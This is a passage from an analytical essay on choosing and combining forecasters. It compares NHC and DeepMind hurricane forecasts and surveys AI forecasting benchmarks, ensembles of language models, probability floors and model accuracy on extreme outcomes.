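The table also compares two ways of building an ensemble. TVCA is a plain average of several models, while HCCA weights models by their past performance. In 2025, HCCA had a smaller Atlantic track error at every lead time, including 162.4 nautical miles at five days compared with TVCA's 189.7. Over 2023 to 2025 together, however, TVCA was slightly better at the longer lead times, so the advantage of performance weights was not constant even with hundreds of forecasts a year.

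Raw errors can mislead because some storms are harder to forecast than others, so the NHC also calculates skill, the percentage by which a forecast improves on a simple baseline. For intensity, the baseline uses only past storms' behaviour and the present storm's recent course. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official five-day intensity error was 20.4 knots, up from an average of 13.6 over the previous five years. But the baseline's error nearly doubled, from 19.9 to 37.8 knots, so the official forecast's skill rose from 32% to 46% even though its raw error was larger.

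Rapid intensification is the closest event in this record to a rare disaster. The NHC defines it as a rise of at least 30 knots in maximum wind within 24 hours, and it accounted for about 10% of Atlantic forecasts in 2025. Cangialosi and colleagues compared errors over 2023 to 2025 for cases in which rapid intensification was happening or was forecast. This selection includes false alarms, so it largely avoids the forecaster's dilemma, in which people score well by predicting disaster every time. In the Atlantic, the official forecast had smaller errors than the models at almost every lead time. In the eastern Pacific, some consensus forecasts and hurricane models did better beyond 36 hours, though the samples were small.

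The official forecast is a kind of ensemble, since specialists compare the models and decide how much to trust each one for a particular storm. Its success in predicting rapid intensification suggests that this judgment adds something that fixed weights do not. The specialists could see the DeepMind forecast, so their results do not show how well they would have done without it.

### Whether the 2025 winner won again

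*The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) reports that James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, found the DeepMind model was the best computer model for both track and intensity in the 2025 Atlantic season. Users could choose a model on its 2025 record and test that choice in the 2026 season. The NHC presentation *What the Models Are Telling Us* warns that the best track model often changes from season to season.

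Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports Franklin's figures for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. The DeepMind model again had the smallest track errors, and at five days it beat the official forecast by as much as 30%. Its intensity forecasts were only about as accurate as the official ones, and the HCCA consensus did better than both. Someone who chose the DeepMind model because it won in 2025 would therefore have done very well on track but could have got better intensity forecasts from HCCA.

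This is good evidence, with some limits, that a track record can identify a better forecaster in advance. The figures stop in early September, before the Atlantic had produced a hurricane. The whole Atlantic season had only one, the fewest since 1925, according to WLRN's *Powerful El Niño brings Atlantic hurricane activity to historic lows in 2026* (2026). Most of the test cases must therefore have been storms in the Pacific, which had an exceptionally active year.

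Comparing one model with an ensemble has also become harder, because the NHC added the DeepMind model to some of its consensus forecasts in 2026 (The Straits Times, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). A consensus that includes the best model can benefit from its accuracy while limiting the damage when that model is wrong.

Users need forecasts to be stable as well as accurate, because an emergency manager can't order and cancel an evacuation every six hours. NHC forecasters knowingly give up some accuracy to avoid such reversals. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, the DeepMind model had the smallest track errors overall, but its early forecasts moved back and forth much more than the official one, which shifted gradually east. Franklin thought that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

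### Two storms on which the models disagreed

Hurricane Melissa began as a weak tropical storm in the Caribbean on 21 October 2025. The steering winds were light, and the models disagreed widely about its track. The American model was especially poor. Gizmodo's *This AI Aced Hurricane Season in 2025* reports that the model's five-day track error averaged more than 500 miles (800 kilometres) because it kept forecasting a turn out to sea that never came.

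According to Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, five days before Hurricane Melissa's landfall, when its winds were only 40 knots, the National Hurricane Center predicted a Category 4 hurricane over western Jamaica with winds of 125 knots. The position it predicted four days before landfall was off by only 11 nautical miles. It gave nearly three days' notice of a landfall at Category 5, the highest category. Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October with winds of 160 knots, equalling the strongest Atlantic landfall on record, and killed 45 people there.

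The DeepMind model had the best track forecasts for Melissa, equal to or slightly better than the official ones. The official intensity forecasts were more accurate than every model's up to four days ahead. The forecasters said the DeepMind model had increased their confidence that Melissa would strengthen rapidly, so neither source replaced the other.

Following the American model would have left Jamaica unprepared. Averaging its predicted position with the others would also have been dangerous if that had moved the predicted track away from the island. An average of positions can place a storm where no model predicts it. A linear pool of probabilities avoids this because it would keep both the chance of a direct hit and the chance of a turn out to sea. Since an unforeseen Category 5 landfall does far more harm than an unnecessary evacuation, even a modest chance of a hit could have justified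 preparing.

The forecasters also had reasons to choose between the models before the outcome was known. *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* (Norcross, 2026) reports that before the season Google let specialists run its model on past storms, and that forecasters then came to trust it over several months of live forecasts. Those months included two other Category 5 hurricanes, Erin and Humberto, so the model already had a recent record on storms similar to Melissa.

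Forecasts also differed for Hurricane Isaias in October 2026. Conventional models initially predicted a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while the DeepMind model predicted one towards the western Florida Panhandle from the beginning, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). The storm came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle. Two correct forecasts of prominent storms are weak evidence of overall accuracy, because journalists write about such storms because of how they turned out. Wallace Hogsett of the NHC told Freedman that performance over a whole season matters more than performance on one storm.

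### Storms outside the training data

The DeepMind model's record doesn't show how it would handle a storm stronger than any in its training data. A physics model calculates the storm from equations that still apply at wind speeds nobody has observed, while an AI model has to extrapolate from its examples. Meteorologists told KJZZ that they often don't know why the AI models get a forecast right or wrong, which makes it hard to judge in advance whether the models will work in new conditions.

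In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues studied gray swans, events that are physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example of them. They removed the strongest storms from an AI weather model's training data and then tested the model on such storms. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), cite this experiment among the studies that found substantial weaknesses in AI forecasts of severe cyclones and record-breaking weather. Those weaknesses raised the concern that AI models do well only in conditions that are common in their training data.

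A good global average score could easily hide large errors inside cyclones. Chalumeau and colleagues note that cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of grid points in global climate simulations. If a model's errors were the same size everywhere and then doubled inside cyclones, its global average error would rise by only about 0.5%.

A follow-up by Sun and colleagues, on Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024, distinguishes extrapolation from what they call translocation. Extrapolation means forecasting an event stronger than any in the training data, while translocation means forecasting a kind of event in a region where it has never happened, though it has happened elsewhere. The distinction matters for judging A because a country's first banking crisis may resemble earlier crises elsewhere, so A's experience could be useful, but nobody has experience of a catastrophe that has never happened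 anywhere.

A model can forecast a storm poorly when the storm behaves unusually, even if its strength is familiar. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined Pangu-Weather, a Chinese AI model, on storms from 2020 to 2024. The model predicted tracks better than physics models overall, but did poorly on the rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. A user who chose it for its average accuracy would have had the wrong model for those storms.

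Chalumeau and colleagues partly answer these doubts. They used 178 cyclones that reached hurricane strength to test newer AI models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one. For storms from 2025, they compared how much probability FGN, a Google DeepMind model, and the European centre's physics ensemble had placed around each storm's actual position. FGN did better on about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare. Its advantage was also proportionally larger near cyclones than across the globe, whereas one would expect it to be smaller if the model did well on average but failed in storms.

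A model that predicts a disaster's location better than other models can still underestimate its severity. At short and intermediate lead times, FGN tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the physics ensemble was closer to the reference data. The range of FGN's forecasts was also not well calibrated. The weak winds probably come from ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather on which FGN was first trained, because ERA5 also underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. Further training on better data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

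The test also excluded forecast runs in which the tracking software could not find the storm. It covered only cyclones that occurred, so it cannot show whether the models give accurate probabilities that a storm will form. The models had trained on decades of weather that included strong storms, so the results show that AI models can forecast rare storms of known kinds, but they don't overturn the finding about storms stronger than any in the training data.

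AI and physics models may also share errors, which would limit the benefit of combining them. The AI models learn from records of past weather that physics models helped to reconstruct. *Newsletter #186* from ECMWF, the European weather centre, raises the possibility that the storm Melissa was too small for the centre's system to process measurements of it properly. In such a case, both kinds of model may start from the same inaccurate description of the storm.

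### How rare an event these records can cover

Weather forecasters can often find and correct a systematic error within a year or two. In 2025 the European centre's AI model forecast storm tracks well, but its intensity forecasts were worse than a simple baseline because they made storms far too weak. In August 2026 the centre introduced a correction for the model's single-run forecasts, which cut the intensity error to a third in tests on the 2025 storms. The centre could do this because it had measurements from many storms to compare with the forecasts.

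The same feedback can reveal errors in fairly small probabilities. The NHC forecasts the chance that a patch of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone, and in 2025 it made 664 such forecasts for the Atlantic. The two-day forecasts were generally well calibrated, but cyclones formed more often than forecast when the NHC gave a seven-day chance of 10% to 30%. Users who know this can raise seven-day probabilities in that range before acting on them.

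The NHC gives these chances in steps of ten percentage points, so A's 0.1% and B's 2% would both round to zero. Its record is therefore no help in choosing between them.

Even a large number of forecasts may provide little evidence about rare events. The COVID-19 hub's case forecasts covered 3,200 counties, states and territories, but one national wave could affect nearly all of them. If outcomes in different places had a correlation of only 0.1, one week's 3,200 forecasts would be equivalent to about ten independent ones after adjusting for the design effect. More weeks of the same wave would add less evidence than a new wave would.

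Seasonal hurricane forecasters lack the advantage of fast feedback. Colorado State University predicts the total energy of each Atlantic season, which combines the strength and duration of its storms. For 2026, it forecast 73% of the average in April, 57% in June and 41% in July and August. The actual total was 16%. Each revision was in the right direction, but the forecasters get only one outcome a year, and the last season with so few hurricanes was a century ago.

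## Tests of AI forecasters, alone and combined

AI forecasters can answer hundreds of questions at once, so they build a track record much faster than seasonal hurricane forecasters. By late 2026 the best AI systems were about as accurate as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. The evidence comes from a benchmark, an open contest and a series of matches against professional forecasters.

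### Parity with superforecasters

The best-known claim of parity comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. The institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly adds questions about future events. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and half are market questions, which come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability.

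The leading system on the benchmark, from the company Cassi AI, counts as a single forecaster but is internally an ensemble. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models, and uses another model to review their reasoning and produce a final probability.

If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was between 14% and 16%. None of these differences is statistically significant, but that doesn't prove the forecasters are equally accurate. The institute warns that many of the confidence intervals overlap, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

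The human forecasts used in the comparison are old and fairly few. In *The Copier Line*, an analysis of the benchmark's published data, Dominus (2026) notes that 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had resolved, and these counted as much towards the overall score as 521 dataset questions. Most AI systems answered later questions, so the institute must adjust for differences in difficulty, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

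For market questions, the adjustment subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040), and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035). Cassi's lead of 0.005 over the superforecasters is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, raises further objections in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters in the 2024 test mostly worked alone and hardly revised their answers, though they normally discuss questions and update their forecasts. Because teamwork improves accuracy, the baseline probably understates what superforecasters can do. Good Judgment also objects that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, need little judgment about new situations.

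These objections weaken the claim that AI has matched superforecasters at their best. They matter less to a client whose alternative is one quick round of answers from a human panel. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. That would fix the problem of the old baseline but might not resolve the objection about teamwork.

### How much the market price explains

ForecastBench shows entrants a recent market price for each market question, so a system could do quite well by copying it. Good Judgment points out that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus calculated what an exact copy would score on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − the square root of the Brier score), so higher is better.

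| Forecaster on market questions | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| A copy of the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Three-quarters of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than a copy. Dominus also tested 527 sets of forecasts against the market. Of these, 442 were significantly worse, and none was significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. (This test used the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the one entrants saw, so it was a harder standard than copying.)

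Cassi's system and the superforecasters do beat the market without the correction. Dominus defends skipping it for these two on the grounds that other people had already singled them out. That reasoning works for the superforecasters but is weaker for Cassi's system, which attracted attention because it topped the same leaderboard.

A forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying, since a good forecaster and a good market should often agree. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. But without a price, the baseline models were barely better than someone who always says 50%, which is a warning for anyone asking about a disaster that no market covers. Systems that can search for information should lose less accuracy without a price, but a high score on market questions doesn't show how much less.

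Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system did as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. But the test covered fewer than twenty cases, because only eight decisions are scheduled each year.

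### Contests against human forecasters

In September 2026 an AI system for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. According to the Hindustan Times, other AI systems came second and fifth. The questions included whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of a ship and how much oil would cost.

The Cup awards the most points to forecasters who stay closest to the right answer for longest, which favours a program that can revise every forecast whenever news arrives. The human entrants also may not be the best in the world. For reasons like these, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* likens high placings in the Cup to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head tests.

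One season's ranking also involves luck. Preseen, an AI forecasting company, came third in the spring Cup but missed the top five in the summer. The summer winner was built by one Texan developer, who spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it and beat four well-funded startups. His system was also leading a separate contest for AI systems at the time, which suggests that his win wasn't only luck.

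Metaculus tests AI systems, which it calls bots, against ten professional forecasters. These tests are stricter because both sides answer the same questions and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on other questions, combines each side's forecasts into a team forecast and compares the two. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

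The bot team clearly lost to the professionals in the second quarter of 2025, with a score of −20.0. In spring 2026 it scored −1.25 on 99 questions, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer, a difference far too small to show which team was better. But four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

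| Test | Human side | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | 39 superforecasters, once, in 2024 | mostly different for humans and AI | no significant difference |
| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | anyone who enters | the same | AI first, second and fifth |
| Bots against professionals, summer 2026 | ten professionals | the same, with hidden answers | no significant difference between teams |

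Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* concludes that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions, and that general-purpose chatbots are about six months behind the specialised systems. The match against professionals supports "equal" better than "beat", and only for a team of bots, not for any single bot.

In the spring, almost every professional beat every bot, yet the bot team finished nearly level with the professional team. Combining forecasts therefore seems to have helped the bots more than the professionals.

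### What a different model adds

Researchers were combining language models well before single systems reached this level. In 2024, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, by Schoenegger and colleagues, compared the median forecast of 12 models with the forecasts of a crowd of roughly 900 people. According to *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, by Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), the two were about equally accurate. This comparison doesn't show whether the 12 models together were better than the best of them.

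Aitchison and colleagues examined which models to combine. They took 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament and collected three forecasts per question from each of five models: GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and an open model that they had trained specially for forecasting. They then scored all 101 possible teams that supply five forecasts per question, with at most three from any one model.

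The best ensemble combined two forecasts from the specially trained model with one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. To measure how much each model mattered, the researchers found the best ensemble without it. On the scoring scale, always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100.

| Model removed | Points lost by the best remaining team |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1.7 |
| Specially trained model | 0.6 |
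| GPT-5 | less than 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | less than 0.1 |

Grok was the third most accurate model on its own, but it was the hardest to replace. GPT-5 and Gemini gave such similar probabilities that either could replace the other, while Grok's forecasts were nearly as accurate and differed more from theirs. The developer of another bot, which came eleventh in Metaculus's spring tournament, had also included Grok because its forecasts correlated weakly with the other models'.

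None of the 101 teams consisted of a single model, because each team could include at most three forecasts per model. The search therefore could not have shown that a single model was best. In a separate comparison that did include single models, mixing GPT-5 with Gemini gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, while moving weight to the specially trained model gained about 2.7.

Aitchison and colleagues used the same 113 questions to choose the best team and to measure its score, which exaggerates its advantage. They gave no confidence intervals and treated the sizes of the gains as only indicative. If the difference between two teams' scores typically varies by 15 points from question to question, the average difference over 113 questions has a standard error of 1.4 points, so even Grok's 1.7 could be chance. The researchers work for Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters.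 They kept every combined forecast between 5% and 95%, so their results can't show whether 0.1% or 2% is the better forecast for a rare event.

Someone who asks several chatbots how likely a disaster is must decide, as the disease hubs must, whether to count similar models as one forecaster. If four similar models give 0.1% and a different one gives 2%, the plain average is 0.48%, just below the 0.5% threshold. Counting the four as one forecaster raises the average to 1.05%.

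### When the average only matches the best model

In *FORECASTGYM*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) found much less benefit from combining models. They used 150 prediction-market questions that opened in September 2026, 144 of which resolved in time for scoring. Every two days while the questions were open, the researchers saved the results from four search services. Each model later read the same saved pages, so it could not see anything published after the date of its forecast.

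This precaution matters because searches about past events often reveal the answer. For 60 of the questions, Tao and colleagues repeated some searches after the outcomes were known, using the search services' own date filters. One service's results nearly revealed the outcome for 92% of the questions. A model that used those results had a Brier score of 0.080, compared with 0.224 when it used pages saved in advance. Aitchison and colleagues also tested models on past questions with date-limited searches, so similar leaks may have improved those models' scores. Leaks that were available to every model would affect comparisons between models less.

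The next table gives the scores for each question's last forecast. Lower is better.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 |
| Mean of the four models | 0.219 |
| Median of the four models | 0.215 |
| Half models' mean, half market price | 0.189 |
| 20% models' mean, 80% market price | 0.179 |
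| Market price alone | 0.176 |

The ambiguity decomposition explains why the mean forecast scored worse than the best model, GPT-5.6 Terra. The four models' scores average 0.225, which is 0.006 worse than the score of their mean forecast, so the spread of their forecasts was about 0.006. Terra scored 0.008 better than the models' average score, so the mean forecast could have beaten it only if the spread had been larger than 0.008.

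A spread of 0.006 means the models' forecasts were typically only about 8 percentage points from their mean. If their errors had been uncorrelated and equally large, averaging would have reduced the squared error to a quarter. It fell by less than 3%, which implies a correlation of about 0.97. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because everyone who says 50% about a coin toss misses by the same amount. But the market's much better score shows that the models also shared errors they could have avoided.

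One question was whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week when the canal's limits allowed at most 226. All four models had read about the limits, yet three of them gave this a probability between 43% and 60%, while the market gave it 6%. On another question, all four models lowered their probability that Norway's central bank would raise interest rates, because their notes emphasised weaker inflation. The market's probability rose, and the bank raised rates.

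More often, the models lacked information they needed, and averaging four models can't supply a fact that none of them saw. Tao and colleagues studied the cases in which the models trailed the market badly, and attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading. These judgments are rough because they were made by a language model that knew the outcomes.

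Changing the source of information affected accuracy more than changing the model. Different search services returned mostly different pages. Switching services changed one model's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the best and worst of the four models were 0.027 apart. Forecasts based on different sources might make a better ensemble than forecasts from different models given the same pages. Tao and colleagues suggest that combining sources may help, but their ensembles used only one source.

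Even so, the average was useful to anyone who had to choose before the outcomes were known. The top three models were too close to separate statistically, and their order changed when they used a different search service. Picking one of the four models at random gave an expected score of 0.225 and a one in four chance of the worst score, 0.244. The average avoided that risk and scored only 0.002 worse than the best model.

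### Combining AI forecasts with a market

Adding the models to the market price made the forecast worse, and the same mathematics explains this. Let *w* be the models' weight and *D* the average squared difference between their mean forecast and the price. The Brier score of the blend is

(1 − *w*) × 0.176 + *w* × 0.219 − *w*(1 − *w*)*D*

The published score for the half-and-half blend implies that *D* is about 0.034. With that value, the formula gives 0.179 for the 20% blend, which matches the result Tao and colleagues found. Giving the models a little weight helps only if *D* exceeds the gap between the two scores, which is 0.043. *D* was smaller than that, so no positive weight would have helped on these questions.

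*AIA Forecaster* reports the opposite result on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets. Its system was slightly less accurate than the market, but a blend of the two was more accurate than the market alone. These findings are compatible, because a forecaster that is only slightly less accurate than the market doesn't need to differ from it much to improve the blend. Information leaks could also have contributed, since most of that evidence comes from past questions. The developers did build a system to detect leaks.

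The same developers found that separate runs of their forecaster could give quite different answers, and that a simple average of the runs was hard to beat. When they asked a language model to read all the forecasts and choose a final probability, it did worse than the average because it gave too much weight to outliers. The model became useful when they had it identify disagreements and search for facts that could resolve them. A client facing forecasts of 0.1% and 10% could do the same before choosing a pooling rule.

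### Choosing the team in advance

Some ensembles beat the best single forecaster only because researchers chose the ensemble after seeing the results. Peng and colleagues used ForecastBench data to show how large this effect can be. They sorted 70 AI forecasters into 16 overlapping groups and tested whether two weaker members of a group could together match its best member.

In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one weaker pair did. But this counts only the best pair in each group, and a user would have had to know which pair to pick. Counting all 1,121 pairs gives a less favorable result.

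| Method | Pairs that beat or equalled both of their members | Pairs that beat or equalled the group's best forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mean | 66% | 6% |
| Weights fitted to other questions | 96% | 28% |

The first column shows that an equal average of two forecasters usually did at least as well as the better of the two. The second column shows the limits of combining when a stronger forecaster is available. Adding more weak members didn't reliably help either. With fitted weights, 12 groups had a successful team of three, and 11 had a successful team of four or five.

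Fitted weights did better here than they usually do in economics, partly because there was so much data. Each group had at least 1,000 shared questions, and half of them were used to fit the weights. Estimating weights for two forecasters from 500 cases adds only about 0.2% to the squared error, by Elliott and Liao's formula. The weights also didn't have to add up to 1, so they could correct forecasts that were generally too high or too low. However, Peng and colleagues found that such corrections alone don't usually explain the gains.

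Part of the advantage may not carry over to new events. Peng and colleagues split the questions at random between fitting and testing, so closely related questions could end up in both sets. For example, one question might be whether it would rain in two cities, and another whether it would rain in only the first. Weights fitted to one would then tend to score better on the other than on an unrelated question.

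In its spring tournament, Metaculus avoided the selection problem by ranking the bots on one set of questions and testing teams of them on another. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of the best two to ten bots scored around −2. A team of four had the highest estimated score, but the scores are too noisy to establish which team size is best or that the small teams beat the top bot.

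Large teams were clearly worse. In the summer, the team of the top ten bots scored −0.26, while all 274 together scored −12.08. When most of the bots are weak, their median is a weak forecast, and adding more bots like them won't correct it.

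## AI forecasters on unlikely, conditional and distant outcomes

Most of the contests between AI systems and people used questions that resolved within months. A decision about a catastrophe may depend on a very small probability, on what would follow if an accident happened, or on events several years away. AI forecasters have much shorter records on these kinds of questions.

### Forecasts with a floor

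Many of the winning bots in Metaculus's tournaments have a floor, a probability they never go below. Among the winners of its fall 2025 tournament, Metaculus found a correlation of 0.48 between limiting forecasts in this way and scoring well. Aitchison and colleagues say they kept their combined forecasts between 5% and 95% because the log score has to stay finite, but any floor above zero would ensure that, even 0.001%. The scoring formula suggests why a bot's developer might choose a much higher floor.

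Metaculus's version of the log score is 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), where *p* is the probability given to what happened.

| Forecast | Score if the event doesn't happen | Score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9 | −897 |
| 5% | 92.6 | −332 |

Raising a forecast from 0.1% to 5% lowers the score by about 7 points if the event doesn't happen and raises it by 564 points if it does. The floor therefore improves a bot's average score if events it puts at 0.1% happen more than about once in 79 times. A good forecaster could easily be wrong that often, by misreading a question's rules or missing a news report. If the true rate is 1.3%, a forecast of 5% is almost four times that rate, but on average it scores about as well as a forecast of 0.1%.

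A bot with a 5% floor gives the same forecast for a risk of 1 in 1,000 as for a risk of 1 in 20, which hides a difference that matters to a client worried about disasters. A client who buys a precaution whenever the risk exceeds 0.5% would buy every precaution if they took the forecasts literally. Combining several such bots doesn't help. If four of them would give 0.1% without the floor and a fifth would give 2%, all five report 5%, and so does any average of them.

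A forecast at the floor is best read as "5% or less". The client can ask the developer for the uncapped number, but the tournament scored only the capped forecasts. Aitchison and colleagues found that removing the cap changed their average scores only slightly and left their conclusions about which models to combine much the same. So on ordinary questions, a developer has little reason to care about the system's forecasts below 5%.

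### Better at thresholds, worse at quantities

Even without the cap, skill on ordinary questions might not carry over to extreme outcomes. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested this on quantities that grow quickly and may then suddenly fall. They used 29 language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked them by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

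Their first test used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations found cities, collect money and fight wars, with AI programs playing against one another. The researchers froze each game at a certain turn, wrote a report of about 350 lines on its state, and asked the models to make forecasts at seven distances into the future. No model could have seen the outcomes in training, because the games were new.

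Some questions needed a yes-or-no forecast, such as whether the Romans would have more money at turn 180 than at turn 60. Others asked for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of an amount. The researchers scored the yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score and the percentile forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the twCRPS with equal weight on every level. The next table gives rank correlations between capability and accuracy. A positive number means that more capable models forecast better.

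| Test | Score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Game, yes-or-no questions | Brier | +0.45 |
| Game, nearest date | CRPS | +0.67 |
| Game, furthest date | CRPS | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | CRPS | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth with a sudden fall | CRPS | +0.61 |
| Measles, 2 weeks ahead | CRPS | +0.64 |
| Measles, 16 weeks ahead | CRPS | −0.42 |

Someone who picked a model for its yes-or-no scores, or for its forecasts of the near future, would have tended to pick a bad one for forecasting distant quantities. The size of the reversal in the game is uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from −0.72 to −0.02, but the wording of the questions doesn't explain the reversal. Merrill and colleagues took the five-number forecasts for the four quantities most prone to decline and converted them into yes-or-no forecasts. The correlation was +0.50 under the Brier score and −0.51 under the CRPS.

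Two forecasts can get the same result on one proper score and very different results on another, as an invented example shows. Suppose nine epidemics in ten end with 1,000 cases and the tenth with 5,000. Two models give a 20% chance of more than 2,000 cases, but one puts its 90th percentile at 4,000 and the other at 100,000. Their Brier scores for exceeding 2,000 cases are the same. The usual penalty for a 90th percentile is a tenth of the error when the outcome is lower and nine-tenths when it is higher. That penalty averages 360 for the first model and 9,860 for the second. The CRPS combines such penalties across all percentiles.

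The more capable models made errors of the second kind. They detected fast growth and extended it further in their upper percentiles, while their lower percentiles hardly moved. In the simulated epidemics, the models received 60 days of data showing rising infections and forecast up to 210 days ahead. A public health measure later cut transmission. The straight-line series also fell suddenly, but extending a straight line could not produce a very large error. The reversal seems to require both accelerating growth and a break in the trend.

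The further training that turns a text-predicting model into an assistant appears to make the problem worse. Merrill and colleagues compared two sizes of the Llama 3.1 model before and after this training, on 100 simulated epidemics. At the furthest date, the training multiplied the error by ten or more in 41% of epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one, but it never did so on the straight-line series.

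### How much the tail study says about disasters

The models received most of these series as bare numbers, whereas an AI forecaster in practical use is told what it is forecasting. Naming the country and start date of a COVID-19 series raised the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. Telling the models in one sentence that the measles figures described a communicable disease raised the measles correlation from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks.

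But knowledge did not always help. Labels made no difference for episodes of hyperinflation, even though four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.6's forecast of Brazilian prices in the late 1980s mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them but still followed the trend, and its central estimate was about seven million times too high. In the strategy game, the reversal appeared although the models had a full report on the situation.

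The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because growth had stopped abruptly in each, so those results can't show how often models fail this way in practice. The measles test is better evidence because it covers every usable season in every state from 1928 to 1962, 1,339 series in all. Influenza, which overshoots less, showed no reversal.

A more basic doubt concerns what counts as a bad forecast. On average, the models' 90th percentiles lay above the outcome in only 61% of the game forecasts and 21% of the measles forecasts 16 weeks ahead, when well-calibrated forecasts would have reached 90%. The common error in the measles test was therefore to set the upper limit too low, which is the dangerous error for a hospital. The more capable models made this error less often, but they scored worse because some of their upper limits were enormous. Three moderately capable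 models from Mistral had an average CRPS of around 400 cases, while several more capable models had averages above 100,000.

The better kind of model therefore depends on the decision. A hospital deciding how many beds to open cannot use a forecast whose upper limit is several million patients. But for a precaution that starts once cases pass a fixed level, the more capable models were more useful. Merrill and colleagues checked forecasts at nine levels of measles cases, and more capable models had better Brier scores at every level, including the highest, which only a tenth of outcomes exceeded.

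None of this evidence covers probabilities as low as 0.1% or 2%. The highest of the models' five numbers is the 90th percentile, and a disaster of the kind forecasters A and B disagree about would fall in the 10% of probability above it.

### Small probabilities in prediction markets

Results for yes-or-no forecasts are more favourable. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) built Prophet Arena, a benchmark based on live prediction markets, and found in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* that many language models had small calibration errors on it. The benchmark covered 1,367 events that had resolved by October 2025 and 72,136 separate claims about them.

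That is about 53 claims per event. An event such as the basketball championship produces one claim for every team, and most of these claims are unlikely and turn out false. The benchmark therefore contains many more small probabilities than an ordinary forecasting tournament. But only one team can win, so these claims are not independent tests. The models also saw market prices, as on ForecastBench, so some of their good calibration may come from those prices.

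Calibration checks usually group forecasts into bins, often ten points wide, so the lowest bin holds everything from 0% to 10%. Suppose a model gives 500 claims a probability of 0.1% and another 500 a probability of 8%. If 10 of the first group and 30 of the second come true, then 4.0% of the claims in the bin have come true, against an average forecast of 4.05%. The bin looks almost perfectly calibrated, even though the 0.1% forecasts were twenty times too low. Scoring the forecasts below 1% separately would reveal the error.

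### A live disagreement about American democracy

Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (August 2026) compares five sources' forecasts of uncommon events that threaten American democracy. The sources are 568 political scientists, the Metaculus community, and AI forecasters from the companies Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. The political scientists answered only six of the questions. The table gives probabilities in per cent.

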